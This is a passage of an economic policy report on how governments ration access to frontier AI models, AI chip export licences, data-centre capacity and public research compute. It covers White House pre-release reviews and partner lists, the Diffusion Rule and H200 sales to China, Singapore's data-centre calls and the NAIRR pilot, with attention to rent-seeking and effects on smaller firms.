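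The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing is consistent with this, since the preview began two weeks after the directive, but it isn't proof, because OpenAI already had other reasons to cooperate. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own policy paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

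Altman seems to have objected to this arrangement. He publicly introduced the preview as "Bad news" and told staff that he did not want to work this way in the long term. A company can want the government to test its models without wanting officials to choose its customers.

| Model | Who could use it meanwhile | Start of restriction | End of restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No customers | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
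| Mythos 5 | No customers until 26 June, then more than 100 approved organisations | 12 June | 30 June for the export controls; access stayed limited to vetted US organisations | 18 days of export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of trusted partners | 26 June | 8 July | 12 days |

All of this happened before the framework that the June order called for was ready.

### A framework that few people have read

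In the last days of July, outsiders still did not know how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model or whether taking part would really be voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The White House met its 1 August deadline but did not publish the framework. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

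The White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies in August. Smaller companies and open-source developers, which let anyone download their models, were mostly absent from those conversations, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs and keeps everyone else from knowing what the framework contains.

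A developer that has read the framework can work out when to approach the government, how much time to leave before a launch and which partners to propose, while one that hasn't may find out about the review only when its model is finished. If a start-up spends $3 million a month on staff and computing, an unplanned 30-day wait costs it $3 million before it has earned anything from the model.

It is less clear how many firms face that cost today. The order concerns only models with advanced cyber capabilities, so most small developers may be far below the threshold, but they cannot check. In mid-October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

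### The company lists and the official one

AI companies were choosing early users before the government took an interest. In April, Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies through Project Glasswing. It wanted to give them time to strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

The government now seems to decide, in part, who may release and use frontier models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report of 17 July that both companies need government approval for their partner lists, under a programme called Gold Eagle. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House says participation is "voluntary". But the report fits the Guardian's account of how officials handled GPT-5.6 three weeks earlier, so officials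 probably have at least an informal veto.

When Anthropic alone decided which security companies could use Mythos, it could have favoured its largest customers over their rivals. The officials now involved have less reason to care about Anthropic's sales, but they may care more about which companies support the administration. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials granting the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the list and its criteria are unpublished.

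Companies already want to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reports confusion about the list outside the administration. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to contact the relevant agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of designation, according to Just Security. This is an early sign of rent-seeking, but it shows only that lawyers thought designation was worth pursuing. Nobody has published what their clients then spent.

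Unclear criteria could reduce that spending. In Tullock's model, firms spend little when spending barely changes their odds, and an applicant who doesn't know what officials want can't easily improve its case. Uncertainty could also lead applicants to spend on personal contacts instead of improvements such as better security, because only contacts might help under any criteria.

Scientists have similar worries about access. According to second-hand accounts among theoretical physicists, a small group of researchers in the United States is arranging preferred access to models and computing time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some academics at an invitation-only workshop reportedly did not want to discuss ideas in front of people connected to the labs, because they feared the labs would use better models to reach the results first. These accounts involve no government, but a private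 list can give its members a head start just as an official one can.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump signed the AI accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. A government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took up the work. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that runs until about mid-February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

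The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the schedule they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance.

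*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

The accord isn't a licence, and none of its reported terms give the six companies an exclusive right to release models. It could still affect newcomers later, because the six can shape what an acceptable audit looks like while no smaller developer is taking part. If a later rule required the same audit from everyone, the six would already have the staff and the auditors. Nobody has proposed such a rule as part of the accord. Congress has also been considering bills, including the FRONTIER Act, that could replace these informal arrangements.

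### The administration's case

The White House denies that it approves releases, and the order's text partly supports this, since a developer may decline to take part. The denial is less convincing for June 2026, when OpenAI acted on a direct request from the White House and Lutnick told the company to get sign-off from other agencies. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose a product for 18 days, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

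A better argument is that security sometimes requires speed. If officials thought that people abroad could trick Fable 5 into helping with cyberattacks, they could not wait months for public consultation on a rule. Limited early access has a similar justification, because it lets defenders find and repair weaknesses first. The June order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse with industry to check software weaknesses and coordinate the release of repairs. Organisations outside the list can also benefit, since a small bank that never uses Mythos 5 can still install a repair that a trusted partner found with it.

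The benefit does not spread in the same way when partners use a model to build products. Legion wanted to use Fable 5 to develop legal software, and a rival with sole access to a better model would have had no reason to share the results. The security argument therefore supports early access for defensive work better than early access in general.

There are also good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Publishing it would show attackers which abilities worry the NSA and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But the order calls only for the benchmarking process to be classified. The coalition's complaint is strongest on how to apply for partner status, how long a review lasts and how a refused applicant can ask again, because the White House could publish all of this without revealing any of the test.

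Open models reportedly fall outside the framework. If so, the many smaller companies that build on downloadable models could keep using them without anyone's approval, which matters for competition. A list of trusted users would make little sense for an open model, since its developer can't take the files back once people have copied them. However, the order's text contains no exemption for open models, and the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check it for one.

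The restrictions were short. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 12 days. A company that loses a tool for 12 days will usually recover. However, Mythos 5 went back only to vetted organisations in the United States after the export controls ended. Anthropic had considered the Mythos models too dangerous for broad release before the government acted, so much of the limited access results from the company's own decision.

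### Competitive harm

The clearest documented harm is that Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and Anthropic lost whatever business they would have given it. Its rivals could serve those customers in the meantime. There seems to be no published figure for how many switched or came back.

Legion's case is the most detailed account of harm to a smaller company, but it comes from a plaintiff's filing that no court tested. Legion argued that AI moves too fast for a company to catch up after losing time while a model is unavailable. Anthropic cut off everyone who used Fable 5, so some of Legion's competitors may have been in the same position. Legion fell behind only those that relied on other models or could switch to them quickly.

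A narrower shutdown would probably have hurt Legion more relative to its competitors. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreign nationals, Legion's Canadian developers would have lost Fable 5 while a competitor with an all-American staff kept it. Small companies that hire abroad would risk the same disadvantage if nationality checks became common.

The exclusion of smaller developers from the August preview is also fairly well documented, although its effect on them is not. The larger fears are about what could happen if the arrangement lasts. Just Security warns that the leading companies could use it to keep competitors out, and that trusted partners could keep privileged access indefinitely. The order would allow indefinite access, but privileged access ended in the GPT-5.6 preview, the one case with a clear beginning and end.

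Because the partner list is unpublished, researchers cannot compare the sales, hiring or funding of companies that got early access with those of similar companies that did not.

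## Who gets AI chips when their export needs a licence?

Chip exports are easier to study than lists of trusted partners because the government publishes the conditions for a licence, though it keeps individual decisions confidential. The rules show who could apply and for how many chips, and company accounts and press reports show some of the chips that arrived.

### How an application moves through BIS

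An export licence usually covers a particular sale. The seller, such as Nvidia or a company that builds servers with its chips, applies to BIS and states the product, quantity, buyer and intended use. BIS may presume approval, presume denial or weigh each application case by case, depending largely on the destination.

*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the procedure's deadlines. BIS has nine days for an initial review and may then send the application to other departments, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials and, if necessary, to a higher one. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting a few kinds of delay, such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

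A slow licensing office can create a queue without any formal cap. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications for all kinds of goods and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The average application took 38 days. By 2025, the average had risen to 62 days and the number of applications processed had fallen by nearly 20%, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), which takes both figures from BIS's reports to Congress.

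Chip companies report much longer waits. In the CSIS survey, 56% of respondents put their average review at more than 180 days, and a third at 300 days or more. Some applicants told the US-China Business Council that they had been waiting for one to two years. These surveys probably exaggerate the waits, because companies with complaints are more likely to answer, and the CSIS survey received only 31 substantive replies. But the official average may understate them. If it counts only finished cases, it leaves out an application that has been pending for two years.

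Staffing is one likely cause of the delays. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blames the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff, and cites reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, held up applications to read the paperwork himself. Several companies in the CSIS survey thought officials were holding applications for China until the leadership settled its policy.

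### The AI Diffusion Rule's quantities

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the quantity of advanced chips that most of the world could buy. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the text, sorts countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely for use in those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would by default refuse licences for exports to China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Each remaining country, including India, Poland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), would have had a cap on the quantity of chips it could receive.

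The rule measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), the same unit as the November 2026 rule. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) converts the largest company allowance, 5.064 billion TPP, into 320,000 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, roughly that of one H100. The chip counts below are the rule's other limits divided by the same number.

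| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | About how many H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the small-order exception, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All buyers with ordinary licences in one capped country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after its government gave the US security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One nationally approved company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
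| The same company in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

Within a country's cap, BIS would have presumed approval until it had licensed the full amount, then refused further applications. The text contains no other method of allocating the chips, so in practice the earliest applicants would have got them. Each application needed a purchase order, but the order could be conditional on getting the licence. A large company could therefore have placed a big order early at little risk, while a start-up still raising money would have had no order to submit.

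The small-order exception helped such firms. A company in India could receive about 1,700 chips a year without a licence if it certified that it had stayed within the limit and its supplier told BIS about the shipments. BIS counted only licensed chips against a country's cap, so small orders apparently did not count towards it. The limit applied to the parent company, so an owner could not get more chips by setting up subsidiaries. The allowance was enough for a research group or a modest AI business, but a large data centre uses tens of thousands of chips.

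### Approved status and the cloud companies

The largest allowances went to validated end users, companies that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The rule created two kinds of approval for data centres.

Only companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies were eligible for universal status. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the French cloud company OVHcloud all met that condition. BIS was to decide complete applications within 30 days. A successful company could then build in any country outside the embargoed group after giving 180 days' notice. It could place up to 25% of its total AI computing power in capped countries, with no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

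These percentages favoured large companies. A company with the equivalent of a million chips could put 70,000 in India, more than the entire cap for India's ordinary buyers. A newcomer with 10,000 chips could put 700 there, fewer than the small-order exception allowed. An American newcomer without universal status could instead seek ordinary licences, and BIS would presume approval for companies based in the favoured countries, but it would have had to apply again for each purchase.

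National status was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, and an approved company needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to build. A Polish cloud firm could apply only for national status, while its German competitor could also apply for universal status. Under one passage of the rule, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a company, but another passage requires an agreement between the two governments. An Emirati company's chances therefore depended partly on diplomacy it did not control. Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba could obtain neither status, even for data centres outside China.

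Approved companies also had to meet demanding conditions:

- Security on the scale of FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, with a yearly check by an accredited assessor.
- No ties to military or intelligence bodies in the embargoed countries, and no dependence on advanced Chinese chips.
- An inventory of chips every six months. Nationally approved companies also had to give BIS a list of their customers.
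- No training of the most advanced closed models in capped countries without permission.

The big American cloud companies already sold services to the US government under FedRAMP High, so they would have had less to change to qualify. A new cloud company would have had to pay for the security work before earning anything from the chips. In economic terms, approval was a standards licence, since the rule did not limit how many companies could be approved. However, the headquarters condition excluded firms from most of the world from the better version.

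Approved status would probably have been worth more than a share of a country's cap. By 2027 one nationally approved company could have held more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary buyers in its country combined, and its chips did not count towards the cap. If several approved companies had built in the same country, competition among them could have kept the price of computing near its cost. With only one, much of the rent would have gone to that company, although Nvidia could have taken part of it by charging more for chips going there.

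### Why the rule never took effect

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but shortly before then BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In April, seven Republican senators had urged Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

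Supporters thought caps would make smuggling harder, keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, and preserve an American lead in compute. The caps never applied to anyone, so neither side's predictions were tested, and nobody can say from experience whether buyers in capped countries would have turned to Chinese chips or the approved cloud companies would have earned rents there.

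The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated older guidance.

### China: the H20 and the government's share

After dropping the caps, the administration negotiated over individual products. One was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit earlier export limits. On 14 July 2025, Nvidia said that officials had assured it of a licence, but weeks later none had arrived, according to a trade-news report on JCtrans. The report quotes an American official who called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Nvidia had to wait despite its size and direct access to the Commerce Secretary.

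In August, Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge was legally problematic.

The arrangement for the H200, a more powerful chip that Trump agreed to allow in December 2025, avoided part of that difficulty by using an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia in Taiwan, and eligible ones had to enter the United States before going to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the government collected 25% on entry. BIS mentions no payment in its summary of the licence conditions, but its January 2026 rule made this route necessary. Only exports from the United States qualified for case-by-case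 review, and BIS continued to presume denial for chips shipped to China from elsewhere.

The tariff moves some or all of the rent from Nvidia to the government. In the earlier example of a $30,000 chip for which buyers will pay $40,000, the tariff takes $7,500 of the rent and leaves Nvidia $2,500 if customs officials value the chip at $30,000. If they value it at $40,000, the tariff takes the whole rent. One argument for the tariff is that companies should spend less on competing for a smaller rent. An argument against it is that a government earning money from each approved sale has a reason to approve sales that it would refuse on security grounds alone.

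### The H200's conditions, and two governments' approval

The January rule covered chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The seller had to keep within the 50% limit and show that the buyer screened remote users of the chips. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory had to test a sample and confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the licence application stated.

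In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). But more Chinese companies were getting American approval at the time (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

The main reason seems to have been that Beijing also decided who could import the chips. It wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors, and it issued import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most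 were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000, according to Reuters reports summarised in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, a figure that covers all Hopper chips, including the H200. This is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 count, because that many chips would be worth $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Nvidia may not have booked most of them as sales, or the count may be wrong.

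On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason. Its $2.4 billion in quarterly sales is the clearest evidence of who gained. If all of those sales had been H200s, with the tariff charged on the full price, the US government would have collected $600 million. The real figure is likely lower, and there seems to be no official total. Chinese chipmakers also gained, because Beijing's limits kept a competitor out of their market.

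Some of the value may have reached intermediaries. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company with American approval to buy H200s. Reporters found its listed address empty, and its owners had ties to a private equity firm under American trade restrictions. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front company, meaning one that holds a right in its own name while an ineligible outsider controls or profits from the use of that right. Nobody has shown that New Matrix was a front or that it received any chips.

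The decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Republic World. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report, connects the approval to his close relationship with Trump. But the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, so access to the president did not always secure approval. Nvidia's sales to China in that quarter were almost 500 times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025, which suggests that a company may need to spend little on lobbying when its chief executive can make the case in person.

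### The Gulf deals and the November 2026 rule

Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 the US government licensed Nvidia and Cerebras, an American maker of very large AI chips, to ship to the UAE and Saudi Arabia on condition of matching, dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States. Officials had to negotiate each case separately. The full terms do not appear to be public, so it is impossible to check who had to invest or whether the investment was new or already planned.

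A licence condition that buyers invest in the United States moves some of the rent from Gulf buyers and chipmakers to projects there. It also favours buyers with a lot of capital, because a state-backed Emirati company can promise billions of dollars of investment and a local start-up that needs 500 chips cannot.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts transactions that involve only "preapproved entities", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also abolishes the small-order exception and the approved status for data centres. A small Emirati buyer that is not preapproved therefore needs a licence for an order that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed with a certificate.

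In the five countries that the rule added to the licensing list, whether a company needs a licence still depends on where it is headquartered. American companies are exempt, so a Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company can order hardware with a delivery date, while a Malaysian competitor cannot promise its customers a date until Washington decides on its licence. The stated reason is that chips sent to those countries are more likely to be diverted, and a company with an American parent is easier to hold to account. That is a reasonable security argument, but the exemption gives the foreign subsidiary of an established company an advantage over a local entrant.

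The rule also affects who can have advanced chips made. Factories need a licence to hand over certain chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". According to Holland & Knight, companies based in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so an Israeli start-up without prior approval faces immediate disruption. The rule's separate limits on data centres that serve Chinese customers cover renting chips held abroad.

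The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the backlog of demand for its chips would protect total revenue. If she is right, the licences mainly redirect chips to other buyers, and restrictions on any one country would do Nvidia little financial harm as long as the shortage lasts.

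### Serving American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting scarce advanced chips to China and other restricted countries. The Senate attached it to its version of the 2026 defence bill, but Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final bill in December 2025.

A month later, BIS included a similar condition in the H200 rule. The seller must certify that exports will not delay any existing or new American order, allowing for normal lead times. The condition protects American buyers as a group but does not govern how Nvidia divides chips among them. A start-up could still wait behind a large cloud company without the seller violating its certification. The seller supplies the supporting data, although BIS says it will routinely check the certifications.

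In April 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to reduce the backlog. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, it would set a 90-day deadline and require reports to Congress and an audit of BIS's reviews. Since the regulations already contain a 90-day limit, the reports and the audit would probably matter more than the deadline.

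### Waiting times and prices for smaller buyers

There seems to be no published figure for how long smaller buyers wait for licensed chips or what they pay. BIS's averages combine chips with every other controlled product and do not separate applications by buyer size. The CSIS survey covered sellers, 94% of which had more than 500 employees, and did not ask about chip prices.

CSIS reports that several companies had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out what was happening to their applications, and concludes that this puts smaller firms at a disadvantage. Part of the licence's value therefore goes to lawyers, in return for information that companies say BIS used to give out routinely. A small exporter that can't pay for this help may not know whether to keep a customer waiting, and that customer may also be a small firm.

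## When governments share out compute, do new firms get any?

Export licences control who may buy chips from a private seller, but some governments hand out the scarce resource themselves. Singapore awards the right to build data centres, while the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India award free or subsidised time on chips. New firms have won some of these awards, but in Singapore nearly every winner was already large. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether an award helped a young company enter a market or grow.

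### Singapore's pause and its two calls

Data centres need a lot of electricity, water and land, and Singapore is a small island with few renewable energy sources. In 2019 the government told the industry that it was pausing the sector's growth while it reviewed the problem, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB). Since the pause ended in 2022, EDB and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the technology sector, have released new capacity mainly through calls for applications, in which companies compete for a limited number of megawatts.

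A limit on megawatts is also a rough limit on chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates that two buildings in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, with 50 megawatts of computing equipment between them, held the equivalent of 34,000 H100 chips. At that ratio, a 20-megawatt site could run the equivalent of about 14,000 H100s.

Singapore officials revised the capacity on offer in their data centre pilot several times. Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022) describes an early plan to approve at most three applications of 10 to 30 megawatts each. The trade publication DCD's *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers* reports that the pool was 60 megawatts, and that by the time the call opened a single applicant could apply for all of it. The agencies eventually awarded about 80 megawatts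 to four companies.

| | Pilot call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Provisional winners announced | 14 July 2023 | 21 August 2026 |
| Energy overhead (PUE) | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | Proposals for renewable or experimental sources | At least 50% of power from approved types of source |
| Proposals received | More than 20 | More than 20 |
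| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 megawatts | 200 megawatts, 50 for each winner |

PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling and other overheads take 25 units of energy for every 100 that reach the computers.

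In both calls, applicants had to show energy efficiency and also explain how they would strengthen Singapore as a technology hub and otherwise contribute to its economy, according to IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) and EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025). They had to state their planned investment and total business spending, and could also include plans for research, product development or training.

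### Who could meet the criteria

The economic test favours large companies. A company that already employs engineers in Singapore can offer a research partnership with a local university, while a new company has to promise one before it has any income there. The green-energy requirement is also expensive. Low-carbon hydrogen counts towards the 50%, but in 2022 DCD quoted an executive at the property firm JLL who said that hydrogen was not yet available at the scale and reliability a data centre needs.

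Some in the industry had asked whether the pilot's criteria left out both small operators and hyperscalers, the cloud companies that run the largest data centres. Jabez Tan of the market research firm Structure Research told DCD that the criteria appeared to favour companies such as Equinix, Global Switch and Digital Realty, which rent space to many customers and connect them to one another.

He was partly right. Microsoft and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, both won in the pilot, so the criteria did not exclude the biggest tech companies. But Equinix won in both calls and Digital Realty in the later one. All four of the 2026 winners already operated several data centres in Singapore, according to a photo caption in The Star's *Singapore allocates 200MW of new data centre capacity to four operators* (2026).

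The clearest newcomer is DayOne, the former international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. It used the pilot award to start building a 20-megawatt data centre, which it describes as its first in Singapore. But DayOne was already an established regional company. Epoch AI puts its campus in Johor at 473 megawatts, more than 20 times the size of the Singapore site.

The agencies answer doubts about selection by saying that they used "an open competitive process" and judged each proposal as a whole (EDB, *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre*, 2026). There is a good practical reason to prefer experienced builders, because if a winner fails to build, its megawatts sit unused, and EDB plans to wait 18 to 24 months before reviewing the need for another call.

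That defence is difficult to check, because the published criteria have no weights and the announcements name only the winners. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot data centre* (2023) says the winners had "significantly competitive propositions" but does not compare them with the other proposals. Small firms may have applied and lost, or they may have seen the requirements and decided not to apply. If they lost on merit, officials could change the scoring or reserve some capacity for them, but if they never applied, the problem would be the cost of meeting the requirements.

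Companies can also ask for capacity outside the calls, through a separate Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme for those with "uniquely differentiated value propositions". EDB's launch notice gives no quantity or deadline for it. The scheme might suit an unusual start-up, or equally a multinational that can offer the government a very large investment.

The winners' promises of research, investment and green energy pass part of the rent to Singapore, much as the investment conditions in the Gulf chip deals passed part of it to the United States. In a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a lawyer named Hanna advised investors and acquirers to account for the winners' obligations in their deals. This suggests that new firms could also enter the market by buying into a winner, though a start-up is unlikely to have the money.

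### Growth across the border in Johor

Companies that could not build in Singapore had a nearby alternative in Johor, Malaysia. Johor's operating data centre capacity rose from 94 megawatts in 2023 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield reported in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). That increase is more than three and a half times the capacity Singapore awarded in its two calls combined. Developers were building another 602 megawatts and planning 2,486 more.

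*Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by an economist at AMRO, which monitors the region's economies, says Singapore's pause helped bring this investment to Johor. It also credits cheap electricity, plentiful water and Johor's closeness to Singapore's undersea cables and skilled workers. The timing fits a mix of causes, since most of the growth came after 2022, when the pause was over but Singapore was releasing little new capacity and demand for AI computing was rising everywhere. Johor would probably have grown without the restrictions, though more slowly.

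Singapore's limit therefore seems to have moved new data-centre companies across the border to Johor more than it kept them out of the market. Yaacob's report mentions that one of them, Digital Halo, has nearly finished the structure of its first facility in Johor. Start-ups that only want to rent computing have benefited less from the boom than the added capacity suggests. Only 0.7% of the rentable space in Johor's data centres was vacant in early 2026, and large customers were taking new buildings almost as soon as they opened.

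Some of the burden falls on people in Johor, where Siew (2026), in *Singapore picks four operators to boost data centre capacity by 200MW*, reports complaints about cleared forests, dust and low water pressure. Singapore is putting its own new data centres on Jurong Island, an industrial area away from most homes. Johor has also become more selective. AMRO says the state rejected about 30% of data-centre applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. In both Singapore and Malaysia, the American chip rule of November 2026 is another obstacle for companies based outside the United States.

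### America's shared research computers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lets researchers use chips without having to buy or house them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, launched it as a pilot in 2024 and says it has since supported more than 800 research projects.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a training presentation for applicants, describes how the pilot allocates computing time. Most applicants write a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, usually in monthly rounds, on whether the project fits the programme's goals, whether the team is ready, and whether it can justify the computing time it wants. A committee then matches successful proposals with particular machines and may grant less time than requested.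 Applicants get a decision within three months and usually need another one to three weeks to get started.

The odds of approval are much better than in Singapore. The pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). That is an approval rate of somewhat under 60%, though the true rate may be higher if some requests were still pending.

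Private firms have had narrower access than universities. An early version of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* let start-ups and small businesses apply only if they already held federal grants, which are themselves awarded competitively. By September 2025 the guidance said that commercial organisations "may be eligible", depending on the opportunity. Projects also have to share their results openly, which suits academics better than companies that hope to sell what they build.

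The programme's "Start-Up" allocations are named for starting a project rather than a company, and Cornell University received one. They give any eligible team a small amount of computing for up to three months so that it can test its software and estimate its needs.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* includes start-ups and small businesses among the intended users but gives no figure for their share. All five projects it highlights belong to universities. Firms may well have received more compute than these examples suggest, since a government agency might choose to publicise cancer research over a company's product.

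### The size of an award beside a training run

Michael and Middelkoop hold up as excellent a request for 50,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and 25,000 on another type of AI chip. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its full rated speed. If the 50,000 hours were all on H100s, the total would be

50,000 × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

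Belfield estimated that training GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than 100 times as much. In practice the gap is wider, because chips rarely run at full speed. A project of this size can test a new method or adapt an existing model, but it cannot produce a frontier model.

Pooling the awards would not have closed the gap either. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that the early pilot allocated about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of computing in total, probably enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

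The federally supported machines described in the 2025 presentation include about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation across five systems. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's single campus in Johor has the equivalent of 584,000 H100s.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members of Congress that NAIRR should give part of its resources to a small number of "big-ticket projects" each year, according to the physics organisation AIP. This would let a few outsiders do research closer to the frontier, but it would leave fewer awards for everyone else. Reviewers would also have to pick the applicants most likely to succeed, who would probably come from well-known universities. Drawing on the pilot's first year, NSF's Antypas suggests that the largest projects may need several institutions to apply together.

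### Companies as suppliers

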